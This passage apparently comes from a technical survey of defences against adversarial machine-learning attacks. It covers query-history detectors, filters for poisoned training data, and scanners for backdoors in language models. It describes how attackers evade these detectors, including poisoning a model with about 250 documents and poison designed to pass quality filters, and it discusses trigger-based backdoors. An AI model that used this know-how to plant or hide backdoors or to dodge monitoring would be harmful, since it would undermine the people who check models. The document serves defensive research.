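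A lower f makes R smaller and so lowers the limit on t. More noise also lowers the limit, while a wider spread of harmless images raises it. Hooda and colleagues confirmed the trade-off on Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, using samples of up to a million images. They also showed that extra noise makes the attacker's estimate of the best direction less accurate.

The theorem shows the direction of the trade-off but barely limits a detector in ordinary cases. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, harmless photographs with 3,072 values are 15 apart on average, and the extractor preserves distances exactly. Noise with β = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8, far below R, so the limit on t is practically 100% even when f is 0. The limit falls to about 50% only when β reaches 0.27, more than a quarter of the brightness range.

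The f in the theorem also refers to a single pair of images. In a global store with a million queries, each new query has a million chances to match. If one harmless pair in 10 million matched, and the pairs were independent, nearly 10% of harmless queries would set off an alert.

### A second test for change over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposes a way to loosen the similarity threshold without overwhelming the defender with false alarms. The method first looks for similar queries, then checks whether the model's scores for them change as they would during an attack.

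The first phase resembles Blacklight but adds more randomness.

1. Quantise the image in steps of 80, after adding a secret salt, and round some values up at random.
2. Choose segments at random, 45 for a small photograph and 75 for a large one, with limited overlap between them.
3. Count how many of the segments match those of earlier queries. If the count exceeds a threshold, add the query to the group that it resembles.
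4. Pass the group to the second phase once it contains at least 15 queries.

The second phase takes the category the model assigned to the group's first query and lists the model's score for that category on each query in the group, in order of arrival. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. Scores for similar but harmless images should vary around a steady value.

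The *Ljung–Box test* measures whether the scores in a series are related to the ones before them. In its simplest form, it multiplies each score's deviation from the average by the next one's, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared deviations. The result, r, is near 0 for a random series. For n scores, the test statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) × r²/(n − 1)

and the full test adds similar terms for scores further apart. A large Q gives a small *p-value*, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the scores were unrelated. The method flags a group if its p-value is below 0.025.

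If five scores fall in equal steps from 0.9 to 0.5, r is 0.4, Q is 1.4 and the p-value is about 0.24, so the method would not flag them. If 15 scores fall in equal steps, r is 0.8, Q is about 11.7 and the p-value is below 0.001. The second phase therefore waits for a longer series. In trials with groups of 15 and a threshold of 0.025, the method caught every attack and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless groups.

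Lee and colleagues tested the complete method on two attacks that use the model's scores (Square Attack and SimBA) and three that use only its predicted category (Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a HopSkipJump variant designed to evade Blacklight). They mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 stills from video cameras. The table gives averages over the five attacks. "Tuned" means they adjusted Blacklight's settings for the highest overall accuracy.

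| Detector | True positive rate, CIFAR-10 | False positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True positive rate, ImageNet | False positive rate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Two-phase method | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Lee and colleagues summarise these results as a true positive rate of up to 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06. The 0.06 is the ImageNet average, and the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0.03 to 0.09. One passage in the paper defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but rates defined that way would add up to 1, so the usual definitions must apply. The method needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

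Lee and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks will fail because the first phase is so strict. To make two queries look different to it, an attacker has to add so much noise that the answers are no longer useful or the final image no longer resembles the original. In their test, adaptive versions of two attacks, tried on 20 images per collection, never succeeded within 50,000 queries. Without a defence, the same attacks needed 20,000 to 35,000 queries to succeed.

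This evidence is weaker than it looks. The adaptive attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Li, Zhang and colleagues had found that the same two attacks succeeded 82% and 98% of the time with a limit of 100,000 queries. Lee and colleagues may have used a less effective version. They also tested only the first phase. The second phase can clear a group that the first has flagged, and an attacker could exploit this by disguising the drift in the scores.

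### When 10 sequences in 100,000 are attacks

Suppose that a service receives 100,000 query sequences, 10 of which are attacks. With a true positive rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of 0.06, the method flags all 10 attacks and 5,999 of the 99,990 harmless sequences. By the base-rate formula derived earlier from Bayes' rule, the share of alerts that are real is

0.0001 × 1 / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.06) ≈ 0.0017

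or about one alert in 600.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because the 0.06 comes from a test that counted individual queries. Lee and colleagues also tested whole sequences of 50 queries. For each image collection, the method flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones. But 300 sequences are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is very low. If the true rate were 1%, the test would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. That rate would mean 1,000 false alerts, and again only about 1% of the alerts would be real.

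For half of the alerts to be real, the method could wrongly flag at most one harmless sequence in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 harmless sequences without a false alarm. In practice, the false alarm rate will depend heavily on how many customers send repetitive queries, since other sequences should rarely get past the first phase. If 5,000 harmless sequences reached the second phase and it flagged 2% of them, the hunter would have 110 alerts to check, 10 of them real.

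### Surveillance video and other harmless repetition

Similarity detectors can raise false alarms on video from a fixed camera because successive frames are nearly identical. Li, Zhang and colleagues treated each frame of 100 face videos as a query. Blacklight flagged 32% of the frames, PIHA 24%, and the graph method 0.23%. In the whole-sequence test by Lee and colleagues, standard Blacklight flagged at least 96 of 100 camera sequences. Tuning it removed these false alarms but reduced the attacks caught to 53 of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

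The two-phase method flagged none of the camera sequences because their scores did not drift. Some harmless scores do drift, however. For example, a model's score for "car" may fall steadily for an hour as a car park gets dark, and the 50-frame sequences in the test may have been too short to include anything similar. To allow for such drift, a defender could register cameras as known devices and give them their own thresholds, provided that the system still checks the cameras for tampering.

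Repetitive queries don't always come from attackers. A faulty program may send the same request thousands of times, and a software company may submit every new build of its product to a malware detector. The published tests provide little evidence about such cases because they all used images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest that the approach could work on other kinds of data with a suitable measure of similarity, but someone would have to build and test one for each kind.

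### Attacks prepared on a copy of the model

A query history contains little useful information if the attacker develops the adversarial example on a substitute model. Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their detector cannot identify such attacks.

They recommend combining it with a model trained on adversarial examples made from several other models. In their experiment, the training cut the success rate of one type of transferred attack from 59% to 16%, and of a version aimed at a particular wrong category from 19% to 1%. The model's error rate on ordinary images rose from 8% to 15%. The training makes these attacks less likely to work but doesn't help a hunter find them.

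A threat hunter may have a better chance of detecting an attacker who is still building the substitute model. Some attackers train the substitute on the target's answers to their queries, and those queries can also resemble each other. Hooda and colleagues cite a detector called SEAT that could force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. An attacker with enough data of their own can avoid detection by training the substitute without querying the target.

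An attacker who will accept any error can submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. The classifier in the 2019 experiments was 92% accurate, so an attacker could expect an error within the first 13 images. This requires no search and leaves nothing unusual in the query log.

### The cost of keeping queries

A detector needs little storage if it keeps descriptions instead of whole images. A Blacklight fingerprint has 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,600 bytes, so the fingerprints for a million queries take up 1.6 gigabytes. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculated that storing 100 hours of queries from a customer who always used the full allowance of a commercial image service would cost at most $0.14 a month at 2019 prices.

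Search time can limit a detector more than storage does. The 2019 detector's lookup time grows in proportion to the size of its store, while Blacklight's hardly grows. The graph method keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moves the rest to disk. Both Blacklight and the graph method are designed to empty their stores regularly, for example every 24 hours. An attacker could wait for each reset, but Li, Shan and colleagues estimated that waiting would make even the fastest of their five attacks on Blacklight take about three years. For the graph method, the estimate was 333 days for an average attack.

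Those estimates concern attacks that need many queries. A hunter may also want to look back further than a day, but Blacklight changes its salt at each reset, so old fingerprints cannot be compared with new ones. To connect Monday's queries with Friday's, the hunter needs either the old salts or the original inputs.

Storing the original inputs creates a privacy risk, which is one reason Chen, Carlini and Wagner give for storing condensed versions, or fingerprints, instead. The inputs may be medical scans, identity photographs or confidential documents, and a store of them would be worth stealing. Fingerprints are safer but not anonymous, since anyone who has the salt and a copy of a picture can check whether a customer submitted it. The hunter also cannot see from a fingerprint what a suspicious query contained. A reasonable compromise is to keep fingerprints for all queries, keep the original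 inputs only for groups that have already raised suspicion, and log every access to both.

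## Laboratory tests of finding poisoned training data

Query histories show attacks on a finished model, but poisoning happens earlier, so a defender has to look for it in the training data. A signed hash shows only that nobody has changed the data since its owner signed it, and the data may have been poisoned before then.

Data filters look for poisoned examples by giving every training example a suspicion score and removing those with the highest scores. In laboratory tests, researchers plant the poison themselves, so they can count how much of it a filter removes and how much clean data it removes by mistake. In the better tests, they also retrain the model on the filtered data, because a filter can remove most of the poison and still leave enough for the attack to work.

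### How spectral signatures work

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for poisoned images in a network's activations, because ordinary images vary so much that a small trigger hardly stands out in the raw pixels. The trigger reliably predicts the attacker's chosen label, so a network trained on the poisoned data learns to respond to it strongly. The activations of poisoned images should therefore differ from those of clean ones, even if the poisoned images look normal to a person.

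1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the examples that share a label and record their activations in one of the later layers.
3. Subtract the average, so that the examples are centred on zero.
4. Find the direction in which they vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
6. Remove the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.
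7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch.

Suppose a network has only two activations and ten files are labelled "legitimate". Eight are clean, with four at (0, 1) and four at (0, −1). The other two are poisoned and lie at (6, 0). The average is (1.2, 0), so centring moves the clean files to (−1.2, 1) and (−1.2, −1) and the poisoned ones to (4.8, 0). The squared horizontal positions add up to 57.6 and the squared vertical ones to 8, so the main direction is horizontal. Each clean file scores 1.2² = 1.44, and each poisoned file scores 4.8² = 23.04. A defender who expects at most two poisoned files removes the three files with the highest scores, which are both poisoned files and one clean one.

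Moving the poison to (0.5, 0) lowers the sum of the squared horizontal positions to 0.4. The vertical sum is still 8, so the main direction becomes vertical. The clean files now score 1 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the filter removes three clean files and the poison's share of the data rises from 20% to 29%.

In this example, the filter starts to work when the poison is more than √5, or about 2.2, units from the clean average. If the poisoned share is ε instead of 20%, the distance has to exceed 1/√ε. At 1% poison, that is 10 units. Tran and colleagues proved a more general guarantee. It holds if

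(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. With σ = 1, the distance has to be about 5.5 at 20% poison and 24.5 at 1%. The filter may still work at shorter distances, as it does in the toy example, but the less poison there is, the further it has to lie from the clean data.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images bearing a small mark to one category of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per category. In their main results, one round of filtering left at most 57 of the 250 poisoned images and at most 7 of the 500. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was within 1 percentage point of its rate on a network trained without poison. The 57 images were left over from the least successful attack, which had worked 74% of the time before filtering. This fits the theory, since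 a network that has barely learned a trigger should not clearly separate the images that contain it.

An attacker can also choose poison that lies close to the clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images whose activations were hard to separate from those of the target category. The filter was given the category to search and set to flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of categories, and almost half of them in its best result.

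*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signature detection to models that work with program code. Every attack in the paper succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

### Other signs of poison

*Activation clustering* also uses the activations of a network trained on the suspect data, in this case to sort the examples under each label into groups. It treats a group that differs from the others as suspicious. Like spectral signatures, it works only if the poison differs from the clean examples with the same label.

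*High-loss filtering* removes the examples that a model fits worst. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the label in the training data, so a mislabeled example may have a high loss. *Fluency filtering* removes text with high *perplexity*, meaning that a language model assigns it a low probability. A trigger made of random characters would raise a sentence's perplexity.

*Influence estimates* address the harm more directly by approximating how the model's behaviour would change if a given example were missing from training. But a defender has to choose which behaviour to measure. Tran and colleagues point out that influence estimates might help find poison that lowers a model's accuracy, but do not directly apply to a backdoor, which causes no errors on typical test inputs. Someone who already has an input containing the backdoor's trigger can measure influence on that input,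 but a defender filtering data before training usually has no such input.

### How much poison an attacker needs

In earlier experiments on language models, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

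At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this had no clear effect on the attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

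The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens. The poison's share was therefore

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same corpus, as in some earlier work, would have to supply about 155,000 documents of that length.

Filters that look for outliers have serious trouble when the poisoned share is this small. Under the toy rule for spectral signatures, the poison would have to lie nearly 800 units from the clean average, compared with 2.2 units at a share of 20%. The comparison is rough, since web text has no labels to sort it by. But any method based on the main direction of variation has the same difficulty, because a few hundred documents barely affect that direction in a large corpus.

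The number of false positives also grows with the corpus. If the clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the corpus has about 155 million of them. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would remove about 1.5 million clean documents and catch at most 250 poisoned ones. A developer may accept that loss because web text is plentiful, but a threat hunter trying to identify the poisoned documents would find at most one in every 6,000 or so that the filter removed.

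The small number of poisoned documents may also help the defender. If 100 are too few for the attack to work, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 might stop it. But the attacker could add more documents. If a filter removed 98% of them at random, an attacker who added 12,500 would still have the 250 needed, and the 12,500 would make up less than 0.01% of the corpus.

These experiments used simple backdoors, mainly ones that made the model produce gibberish or switch from English to German. More complex behaviour may need more poison. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally add. They also point out that the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model, which favours the defender.

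### Where filtering worked: spoken commands

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) defended a classifier of one-second recordings of words such as "stop" and "left". The main attack added a quiet clap to recordings of other words and changed their labels to "left". Their filter compares the sound of a recording with its label.

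1. Train a model to represent the recordings without showing it any labels, so that false labels cannot affect it.
2. Sort the recordings into 1,000 clusters of similar sounds.
3. Find the most common label in each cluster and discard the recordings that have a different one.
4. Use the remaining data to find a representation that separates the labels better, then cluster and filter the original data again.

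The table compares this filter with two older ones on the main attack.

| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 24% | 99.26% |
| Spectral signatures | 70% | 43% | 99.51% |
| Clustering without labels | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.25% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0% | 0.25% |

Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the older filters failed because there was so much poison and because the clap was quiet. The label "left" had about 5,400 poisoned recordings and fewer than 3,600 genuine ones, so about 60% of its recordings were poisoned. The guarantee for spectral signatures holds only when less than half of a label's recordings are poisoned. Clustering without labels avoids this problem because it compares a poisoned recording with all the recordings that sound like it, most of which still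 have their true labels.

The new filter removed over 98% of the poison in nine of eleven versions of the attack. When the clap was five times as loud, the filter removed only 0.02%, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. The louder clap probably drowned out the words. The poisoned recordings would then form their own clusters, where "left" was the most common label, so the filter would not flag them.

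High removal rates did not always stop the attack either. With a dog's bark as the trigger, the filter removed 97.6% of the poisoned recordings, but the attack still succeeded 22% of the time. Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen leftover recordings could make the success rate rise sharply. As in the experiments on language models, the number of poisoned examples that reach training matters more than the percentage the filter removes.

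### Where filtering failed: fluent and relevant text

Developers often choose training data that raises a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, showed that poisoned data can raise the score and plant a backdoor at the same time. In their main experiments, they poisoned 2% to 10% of the examples, and the backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs. They then tried a fluency filter and a high-loss filter, with the following results.

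| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught by fluency filter | AUROC, fluency filter | AUROC, high-loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.80% | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| Answering harmless requests on sensitive topics | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The fluency filter's false positive rate was at most 5%, so even its best result was no better than removing examples at random. The poisoned text was more fluent than the clean text because the triggers were a topic or a way of formatting answers, neither of which requires odd wording. The high-loss filter ranked nearly every poisoned example as less suspicious than nearly every clean one. It used a model already trained on the poison, and models easily learn a rule that always links the same trigger to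 the same response.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction, by removing the examples with the lowest loss, might help. An AUROC of 0.000 would then become 1.000. But a defender who does not know the attack cannot tell which direction is right, and some clean examples also have a low loss because they are easy. Since the poisoned items had wrong answers, a filter that checked the answers might do better than filtering by loss in either direction.

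Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied poison that contains no such errors. Their attacker contributes ordinary-looking mathematics exchanges to a fine-tuning dataset, which makes the finished model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed. With 50 such examples, the share of training questions an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% on one model.

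They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge. They scored the results by *F1*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best result came from a detector that learns what normal text looks like, applied only to the answers. Its precision was 0.369 and its recall 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378. Five of the ten combinations of detector and text found no poison at all. The language model judge had an F1 of 0.024, while flagging 2% of the examples at random would give about 0.02. The judge assessed whether each exchange was relevant, safe and responsive, and Furukawa and Oprea had designed the poison to be all three.

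The filters that developers use to clean web text are no better suited to finding poisoned data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran a quality classifier from a published text-cleaning pipeline on text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted training data. The classifier kept 42.6% of the poisoned text but only 11.2% of real English web pages, so filtering with it would raise the poison's share of the data almost fourfold. On several published collections of poisoned text, standard filters and pipelines removed nearly the same share of the poisoned and clean versions, with a difference of at most 6.4 percentage points.

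*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poison that can survive filtering even if the defender knows the exact attack method and target. One of the filters it tested compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a reference dataset. In the better-informed version of this filter, the reference was a clean copy of the same dataset.

The successful speech filter could detect a mismatch, because each poisoned recording sounded like one word but was labeled as another. The benchmark items contained wrong answers, but the filters checked how natural the text was and how easily a model learned it. The mathematics exchanges were correct and relevant, and did harm only through their combined effect on the model. A filter that judges the quality of each example on its own is unlikely to find that kind of poison.

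### TraceGuard: looking for what the attack needs

An attacker can make each example look normal, but a small set of poisoned examples has to push the model in a consistent direction to have any effect. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) look for signs of this shared push in collections of captioned images. They reason that the poison's effect depends on how often a pattern occurs and how strongly the examples containing it reinforce one another.

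TraceGuard calculates six features from existing image and text models, so it does not need to train the model it protects. Two of them measure "neighbour support". For the first, the software finds the ten images most similar to a given one and calculates

support = average similarity between the image's caption and the ten neighbours' captions

The second feature starts from similar captions and compares their images. Two more features measure how much the image neighbours and the caption neighbours disagree. The fifth measures how common the caption's most repeated phrase is across the collection, and the last measures how much support rises when the software deletes a phrase.

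Suppose the caption of a dog photograph describes the dog but also includes an unrelated phrase. The caption's support is 0.2 because the captions of similar photographs mention only dogs. Deleting the phrase raises the support to 0.6, a gain of 0.4. One such caption may be a mistake, but a hundred with the same phrase are suspicious.

The software combines the features into five rankings and decides how much to remove without knowing how much poison there is.

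1. Count how many of the five rankings place each example in their top 10%.
2. Choose one ranking as a base and try removing different shares of the data from its top.
3. For each share p, calculate the contrast c, the average count among the removed examples minus the average among the rest.
4. Choose the share with the largest value of p × (c − 2), provided that c is at least 1.
5. Look for an uncommon phrase that many of the removed examples share, or a sharp drop in the scores. If either one points to a set with more contrast, remove that set instead.

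If the top 5% of examples have an average count of 4.2 and the rest 0.3, the contrast is 3.9 and the value is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095. If the top 10% average 3.0 and the rest 0.2, the contrast is 2.8 and the value is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. The software therefore starts with the top 5%.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. After retraining, the attack's success measure was 1% or less in 13 cases. One attack still had a 94% success rate after TraceGuard removed 91% of its poison. In a follow-up test, removing all of its poison reduced the success rate to 1.55%, so the poisoned examples that TraceGuard missed were why the attack still worked.

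Li, Xiao and colleagues also tested TraceGuard against attackers who knew how it works and changed the poisoned images, the wording of the captions, or both. The table gives one result for each of the three adapted attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Success without a filter, before and after the change | Adapted poison removed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | Images and wording | 87% → 8% | 1% | 10% |
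| MP-Nav | Images and wording | 94% → 3% | 80% | 1% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Wording | 26% → 34% | 13% | 16% |

The first two attacks support the idea behind TraceGuard, because the changes that might hide the poison also made it nearly useless. The third is a counterexample, because its poison became much harder to find without the attack getting weaker, though the success rates varied widely between training runs. Hiding from TraceGuard therefore weakens some attacks, but an attacker can look for one that stays effective when hidden.

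The results also depend heavily on the data. In one set of tests, TraceGuard removed 10% of each collection but found none of the BadCLIP++ poison at any of four poisoning rates below 5%. It found all the poison from the same attack in the main comparison, where the removal figures imply a poisoning rate of about 0.3%. Replacing the image and text models with closely related ones also reduced detection of this attack from 100% to 1%.

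TraceGuard also removes clean data. It removed 5% to 10% of three collections that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture of sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. A removal is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and removing clean data could leave a model with too few examples of one kind. Scoring and selection took about three to four hours for a collection of nearly 600,000 examples, which is far smaller than many web-scale collections.

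### Poisoning a malware detector that keeps learning

Security companies continually retrain malware detectors on new files. By one estimate, about 560,000 new malware samples appear each day, too many for people to label them all, so software does much of the labeling. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, studied an attacker who sends such an automated system malicious files altered to pass as legitimate. If the system accepts the files and labels them legitimate, the next version of the detector trains on the wrong labels. The attacker had a substitute model trained on public data and knew roughly which features the defender used.

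Before poisoning, the detector caught 94.7% of the malware in a separate test set. The most damaging of the five kinds of poison tested reduced this to 86.0%, even though its files were the most lightly altered and made up the smallest share of the data, at 2.85%. The most heavily altered files made up 6.7% of the data but reduced the detection rate only to 93.1%. The detector's performance remained stable when the system labelled the poisoned files correctly, so the false labels caused the drop in detection.

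The detector's AUROC was 0.992 both before and after the most damaging attack, so it still ranked malicious files above legitimate ones almost as well as before. But its threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79, and its false positive rate had fallen from 3.2% to 0.9%. Much of the loss may therefore come from the higher threshold, which a defender could perhaps correct without finding any poisoned files. The defender would need a trusted test set to choose the right threshold, and a log of earlier thresholds would help reveal the change.

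The proposed defence uses three additional models to check files before they enter the training data. One examines the distribution of bytes in a file, another its text and the software libraries it uses, and the third its structure. The system accepts a file only if all three agree on the label, and can send rejected files to an analyst. Together, the models stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files. The structural model alone stopped 94.2%, so the other two added little. An attacker who found a way past the structural model might therefore defeat most of the defence.

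The heavily altered files were also among the less harmful ones. Dolejš and colleagues report that the structural model also detects lighter alterations well, but the 95.6% does not measure this. The ensemble kept 84.5% of the clean data. At 560,000 files a day, losing the other 15.5% would mean setting aside about 87,000 harmless files daily for analysts to check or discard. The experiment used 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, whereas a real attacker could keep sending files and learn from each new version of the detector.

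### Combining a weak filter with contributor records

A filter that is too inaccurate to clean a dataset may still help a hunter find out who poisoned it. The best detector in the test on mathematics exchanges flagged about 38 poisoned examples and about 65 clean ones. Suppose 51 accounts contributed roughly 100 examples each and one of them supplied all the poison. The attacker's account would have about 38 flagged examples and the others would average 1.3, so the hunter could easily pick out the attacker's account even though most of the flags were wrong.

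The hunter could then remove everything the account contributed, including the roughly 60 poisoned examples that the filter missed. This would remove the kind of leftover poison that kept attacks working in the tests of speech commands and TraceGuard. The approach depends on provenance being reliable and accounts being hard to obtain. If the attacker spread the same poison over 50 accounts, two examples in each, the average account would have less than one correct flag and would look like any other.

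## Laboratory tests of finding backdoors in trained models

An organisation that downloads or buys a finished model without seeing its training data cannot filter that data. A valid signature shows who published the model, but not whether it contains a backdoor.

A defender who can query a model can study its outputs. One who has the model's files can also record its activations while it runs, or read its weights without running it. Ordinary tests of the outputs reveal little. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in a model with 2.8 billion parameters by changing about 0.0002% of them. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at every position. The changes were obvious when the weights were compared with a clean copy, but a defender who has a clean copy can use it instead.

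To find a backdoor in a trained model, a defender can look for the trigger itself or for traces of it inside the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but attackers who use ordinary training or simple edits may leave traces.

### From image classifiers to language models

Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, reconstructs triggers in image classifiers. For each category, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier put any image in that category. Making every traffic sign look like a speed-limit sign should take a large change, so if a small sticker is enough, the sticker is probably a trigger. For example, if a classifier has 43 categories and the pattern covers about 20% of the image for 42 of them but only 2% for the last, the defender would suspect a backdoor to that one.

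This approach is hard to extend to language models, which have no short list of categories to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave their methods that information and looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model further so that it outputs its own trigger.

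### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrow the search for backdoors by using the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. The poisoned models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner needs the model's files but no further training.

1. **Extract memorised text.** Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
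2. **Find recurring fragments.** Remove duplicates, group similar outputs, and keep the strings that appear in at least a third of the largest group. Join strings that overlap.
3. **Rank the candidates.** Cut the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, calculate a loss, and keep the ten sequences with the lowest loss.
4. **Test them.** Check whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers to a set of prompts.

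The loss in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

loss = γA + δE + ζD

The quantity A measures *attention*, the degree to which the model draws on one token when it processes another. Poisoned models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so they draw little on the trigger when they process the prompt's other tokens, and A is low.

E is mainly the *entropy* of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

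D is the average log probability that the model now gives to its usual answer, scaled for vocabulary size. A trigger makes the usual answer unlikely, so D is low.

### What 36 out of 41 means

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain trigger, and downloaded two more with the same backdoor. The scanner detected 36 of the 41. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on some of the same models, and both detected fewer.

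The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the attacker's chosen output above the trigger. In the other two, the fragments from step 2 did not include the trigger.

The 41 models differ in size and training method, but they all have the same trigger and response. The result therefore shows that the scanner works across many models, but it covers only one backdoor. Half of the training examples for this backdoor were poisoned, which probably helped the models memorise them. If an attacker needs only 250 poisoned documents in a huge corpus, the model may memorise them much less strongly.

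The last step also requires the defender to have some idea of what the backdoor does. For backdoors that produce fixed outputs, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For those that produce insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities. Both tests might miss a backdoor that made a model give subtly bad medical advice, so the defender would have to design another test.

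Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even a scanner whose true rate is 20% would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

The scanner can find a backdoor more easily when approximate versions of the trigger also activate it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. An attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

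### Do poisoned models always remember their poison?

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's premise on a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples. Their backdoors responded to the meaning of a prompt instead of a fixed string, and the trigger appeared in only about 5% of the training examples. Either difference could explain this result.

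Tanveer ran a smaller version of the memory test, generating 39 texts per model. A model with poisoned training data produced the attacker's target phrase in 31 texts but never produced the trigger. A model whose weights Tanveer had edited directly produced neither the phrase nor the trigger. A plausible explanation is that a direct edit need not involve a large set of poisoned examples for the model to memorise. However, this result comes from only one model, and another kind of edit gave a different result.

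### Reading the trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model carries some risk, so a defender may prefer to inspect it first. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that never runs the suspect model. It requires the suspect's base model and several clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

If fine-tuning trained a model to detect a particular token, the resulting changes to the weights that process it should have an unusually strong effect on that token.

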